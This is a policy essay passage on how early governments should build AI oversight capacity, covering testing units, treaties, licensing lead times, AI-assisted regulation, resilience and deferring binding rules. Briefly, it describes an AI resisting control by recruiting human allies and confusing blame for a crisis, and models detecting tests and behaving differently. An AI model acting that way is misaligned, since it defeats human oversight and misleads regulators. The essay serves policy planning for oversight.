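A minister who expects a dangerous capability within three years should put most effort into testing, incident reporting and emergency powers under existing law, using borrowed experts. A treaty begun now would arrive too late to prevent the first harm, though it might limit later harm. If the minister instead expects the capability in the late 2030s, the testing unit could wait, but treaty talks should still start soon because a treaty takes the longest to put in place.

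Since neither minister can rule out the other's forecast, a cautious government would start some of the work that each forecast calls for. Testing units cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, and a small team can design treaty inspections before governments commit to anything. The testers' experience would also help the people who write the standards and the treaty.

Governments could also try to make the capability arrive later, since a year's delay in *T* helps as much as taking a year off *L*. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that a company without such protection would find it hard to slow down later, because someone could steal a powerful model it was holding back.

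### Could urgency make up for a late start?

Frightened governments can act much faster than usual, as the United States did when it hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in a year. This suggests that lead times measured in calm periods are longer than a government would need in an emergency, and that it could wait until the danger is clear and then hurry.

In the invented example, waiting three years would still be a mistake unless the government could then cut lead times by more than half. If it built everything in half the usual time, it would have a 42% chance of being ready, compared with 50% for a government that started now and built at the usual speed. A government that had already started could also speed up in an emergency, and it would already have trained staff to teach new recruits.

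Hurrying also requires officials to notice the danger in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company with full access to its own models can fail to notice that they have crossed such a threshold, a government without testers is likely to find out even later.

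An AI crisis might also be harder to understand than a plane crash. Christiano warned in another of his Toronto lectures that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and confuse people about whether the AI, the government or a technology company had caused the problem (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This scenario is speculative and wouldn't apply to an ordinary accident. But if it is realistic, governments would find it hardest to act during the crises that most required action.

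Military procurement can give a misleading impression of how fast a government can prepare. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, according to *The 30-Day problem* by Enow, a public policy student. That deadline covers only deployment, since someone else has already built the models. Enow suggests letting standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within limits set by elected representatives. This could work well, but the experts have to be in place before the emergency.

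### AI as help for the regulator

Regulators can use AI, and it may shorten some of their slowest work. It could sort public comments, draft rules and run tests. It could also check applications for missing information, a task that took the nuclear regulator's reviewers months in the early 1970s. A regulator founded in 2029 might therefore need fewer people than one founded today.

AI would shorten the lead time only if it sped up steps on the critical path. The hypothetical licensing agency described at the start took 60 months to grant its first licence. If AI halved the time needed for both training and review, the agency would grant the licence after about 42 months. Some of the saving would be lost because trained reviewers would have to wait for the laboratory. Even if training and review were instantaneous, the agency would still need 32 months to get its law passed and build the laboratory.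 AI also wouldn't speed up treaty ratification or shorten a fixed period of public comment.

Developers also benefit from AI, perhaps more than regulators do. Suppose AI cuts every lead time in the readiness example by 30%, as in the licensing case, but also halves the time until the dangerous capability arrives. A government that starts now would then have a 33% chance of being ready, down from 50%. AI would help the regulator only if it shortened the lead time by a larger proportion than it shortened the time until the capability arrives.

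How much AI helps a regulator also depends on the kind of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If the gap persists, AI will help a regulator much more with running a hacking test than with deciding whether a developer's safety argument is convincing. It could also slow the automation of AI research, which would give governments more time.

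A regulator also needs people who can check the AI's work. Models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so an agency that relied on one model to judge another could miss a fault in both.

### Support before the danger is visible

An institution founded before the public sees a danger has few defenders when politicians look for savings or the government changes. The US AI Safety Institute lost its original name and purpose within about two years. Founding an institution early wastes money if it is likely to close before it is needed.

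But a government that waits for public support may face stronger opposition when it acts, because an industry gains influence as it grows, as Callander argues in *Regulating AI* (2025). Public anger after a disaster could overcome that opposition, but the government can't choose when a disaster happens or what people will demand afterward.

Building expertise may be easier to defend than imposing new restrictions. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that people worried about AI catastrophes and people worried about AI's present harms both need a government that understands the technology. An early testing body could earn wider support by working on current problems, such as fraud or attacks on hospitals, but it would then have less time for the rarer dangers it was founded to study.

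### Adaptation instead of a dedicated agency

Kapoor and his colleagues doubt that controlling AI models should be the main defence. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience the most neglected defence. A resilient hospital, for example, could keep treating patients after a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet.

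This argument is strong for harms that a regulator of a few large developers could not prevent. Wallsten similarly suggests that governments may be unable to stop small groups from misusing widely available models, and that better detection and defences matter more in such cases. If so, money intended for a licensing agency might do more good at a cybersecurity agency or a public health laboratory.

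But slow adoption gives little protection against hackers, who can use a new model on the day they obtain it. Resilience also takes time to build, because thousands of organisations have to replace equipment and train staff. The readiness condition therefore applies to adaptation too, which may take longer than setting up a testing unit. Testers can help defenders by telling them what the next models will be able to do. Kapoor and his colleagues want both new and existing institutions to play an important part, and they call for serious reform of the existing ones. Their argument affects what a government should build more than when it should start.

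### Preparing first and deferring binding rules

A government can start slow work that is easy to reverse while putting off rules that are hard to change. It can hire and train testers, build secure laboratories, try out inspections and draft a bill before imposing requirements on companies. This keeps the early cost low and reduces the risk of writing a bad mandate into law.

Wallsten proposes an even more cautious first step, an independent research institution with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. It would study whether, when and how governments should regulate AI development. Wallsten says its founders should revise or abandon it if it has influenced no decisions after five years. But Wallsten expects the basic research to take a decade or more, which would be too late to help much if the forecasts of shorter timelines are right.

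How much time preparation saves depends on how long the law takes. Suppose preparation takes four years, the government can work on the law at the same time, and the institution is ready once both are finished.

| Plan | Ready if the law takes 2 years | Ready if the law takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Start both now | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| Prepare now, start the law in year 2 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
| Prepare now, start the law in year 4 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
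| Start both in year 4 | Year 8 | Year 9 |

If the law takes two years, the government can defer it for two years without delaying the institution. If it takes five, as in the EU, every year of deferral delays the institution by a year. In that case, a government that prepares but doesn't start on the law until year 4 is no readier than one that did nothing until year 4, though its staff might help legislators write a better law.

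Companies may also argue that voluntary testing makes a law unnecessary, then withdraw their cooperation when it becomes inconvenient. An institution that begins by testing may continue to focus on testing. Wallsten observes that national AI safety institutes test models because testing is measurable, even if other questions matter more.

A government could reduce these problems by starting the bill now but delaying its strictest duties. The first version could require developers to report incidents and give testers access, and it could include emergency powers that expire unless legislators renew them. Licensing could wait until the testers know what a licence should require. Legislators could agree on events that would bring the decision on licensing forward, such as a model passing a particular hacking test. They should also set a fixed date for the decision, in case nobody notices such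 an event in time.
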